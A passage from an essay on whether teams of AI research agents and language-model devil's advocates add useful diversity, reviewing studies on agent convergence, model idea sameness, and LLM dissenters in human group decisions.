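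Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving teams either vague or specific directions, with or without a shared survey, and running seven teams under each of the four conditions. At Chen and colleagues' rate of about $4 an hour for each agent, 28 teams of five working for 48 hours would cost about $27,000, plus the computing needed to train the models. A human fellowship would need years to recruit enough people for a comparable test.

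### What changes when there is no score

Both studies gave the agents a score to improve, and people choosing a research agenda don't have one. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with a single, objective measure of success and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less tidy. An AAR can find out the same day whether a neglected training method raises the score, while a researcher may work on a neglected agenda for five years and still not know whether it would make a very capable system safe.

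A team with a reliable score can recover quickly from converging too early by trying another method. A research field can't count on recovering so quickly, so variety may be more useful there than it was for Chen and colleagues' agents. But variety could also be less useful in a field where researchers can't tell which approaches are working.

The agents also explored only different methods within a research agenda. Chen and colleagues' teams could choose between many ways of training a model, but they couldn't decide that the benchmarks measured the wrong thing or that the field should study debate instead.

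A team that works to improve its results on a single benchmark can settle on a method that works poorly on others. Chen and colleagues had a team improve a model's score on just one benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). The team's best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second benchmark for the same fault and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. A field that judged every agenda by one convenient test could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

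Wen and colleagues suggest that a large and varied supply of ideas might make up for AI systems' lack of research taste, the ability to sense which ideas will work. That is plausible when experiments take few resources and the results can be ranked by a score. It is a much weaker argument for letting AI agents choose research agendas, because somebody would still have to judge the agendas.

### Sameness in ideas from language models

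The undirected agents' convergence on self-training fits a wider pattern in ideas from language models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that models could produce excellent product ideas, but the ideas were less diverse as a set. This held across different models, tasks and ways of prompting, and the loss of diversity was largest on complex, open-ended problems. Choosing a research agenda is a very open-ended problem, although the study did not test research ideas.

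Prompting a model to be more original may not solve this. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas still resembled one another, even when the models came from different companies. If ten agents propose the same surprising method, each proposal may count as novel, but the team still has only one approach. Chen and colleagues' novelty rule could have this problem because it compared each proposal with existing work, not with what the other agents were doing.

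### Teams of different models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. They think a diverse group searches more widely, takes longer to abandon unpopular ideas, and can let some members be cautious while others take risks. AI agents could also disagree without the personal friction that makes diversity harder for people.

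Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. Developers can add randomness to a model's outputs, prompt copies of the model to take different perspectives, or use models with different training data or designs. They think the last of these creates the deepest differences, because such models are less likely to make the same mistakes. For the same reason, they don't think it is enough to tell a model to play devil's advocate against itself. For example, if its training data left out an important fact about a chemical reaction, the model will probably miss that fact as a critic too.

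This is a good argument against relying on one model to check itself, but *IDEAFix* suggests that buying models from several companies could add less variety than a funder would expect. The directed team in April consisted of copies of one model with different prompts, so varying the prompts may already provide some of the benefit at lower cost.

Singer and Garzino Demo rely mainly on formal models and the history of human science, including the standard account of the ulcer case, which Radomski and colleagues dispute. They also recommend dividing agents into partly isolated groups, so that a cautious manager can't stop a risky idea and one group can try to replicate another's results. Neither AAR study tested isolated groups or teams that combine different models. A useful experiment would compare a team of different models with a team of copies of the best model, at the same total cost.

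### Language models as devil's advocates for people

A language model may be more useful as a critic of people, because its blind spots differ from theirs. Disagreeing also carries no career or social risk for it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an earlier experiment in which, under some conditions, a model playing devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk.

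In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a dissenter in groups with unequal power. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups discussed workplace decisions, such as whom to promote, and their instructions led the junior to prefer a different option from the seniors. Each group had two discussions, and in one of them GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

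People were more satisfied with the decision when the model took part, with an average rating of 5.89 out of 7, compared with 5.31 without it. They didn't feel significantly safer speaking up. The tasks had no correct answer, so higher satisfaction doesn't show that the decisions were better.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 groups of the same kind. In half of them, a model made its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior member could also send the model a private objection, which the model reworded and posted as its own. The first half probably includes the 12 groups from the 2025 paper, since some of the averages in the two papers are identical, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

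Juniors rated their overall experience at 3.8 out of 7 without the model and 4.9 when it made its own arguments. When it could relay their objections, the rating fell to 2.9, and they felt less safe speaking up. Some had expected the model to give their views more weight, but seniors found it easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

This resembles Nemeth's finding that a sincere objection lost its benefit when it came from an official devil's advocate. In Lee and colleagues' groups, the objection was real, but listeners could not tell that a person believed it. Across all conditions, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. A laboratory that invited anonymous criticism of its research agenda through a chatbot could therefore make junior staff feel even less heard.

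Experiments on tasks with a correct answer have had conflicting results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, the experiment about host cities, some groups had a human facilitator and others had GPT-4o. GPT-4o got people to share more information, but neither facilitator significantly changed the groups' decisions.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a more adaptive system in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three candidates for a faculty job. After each message, GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another option, but it posted nothing if it rated none of these useful enough. It was not given the facts about the candidates or told which one was best.

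All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without the model (33%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (57%). The result was the same whether the model wrote to each person privately or to the whole group. This is good evidence that the system as a whole helped, but Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and reminders.

Some of the improvement may also have come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the model. The members started with information that favoured different candidates, so many groups may have needed help agreeing more than they needed another objection.
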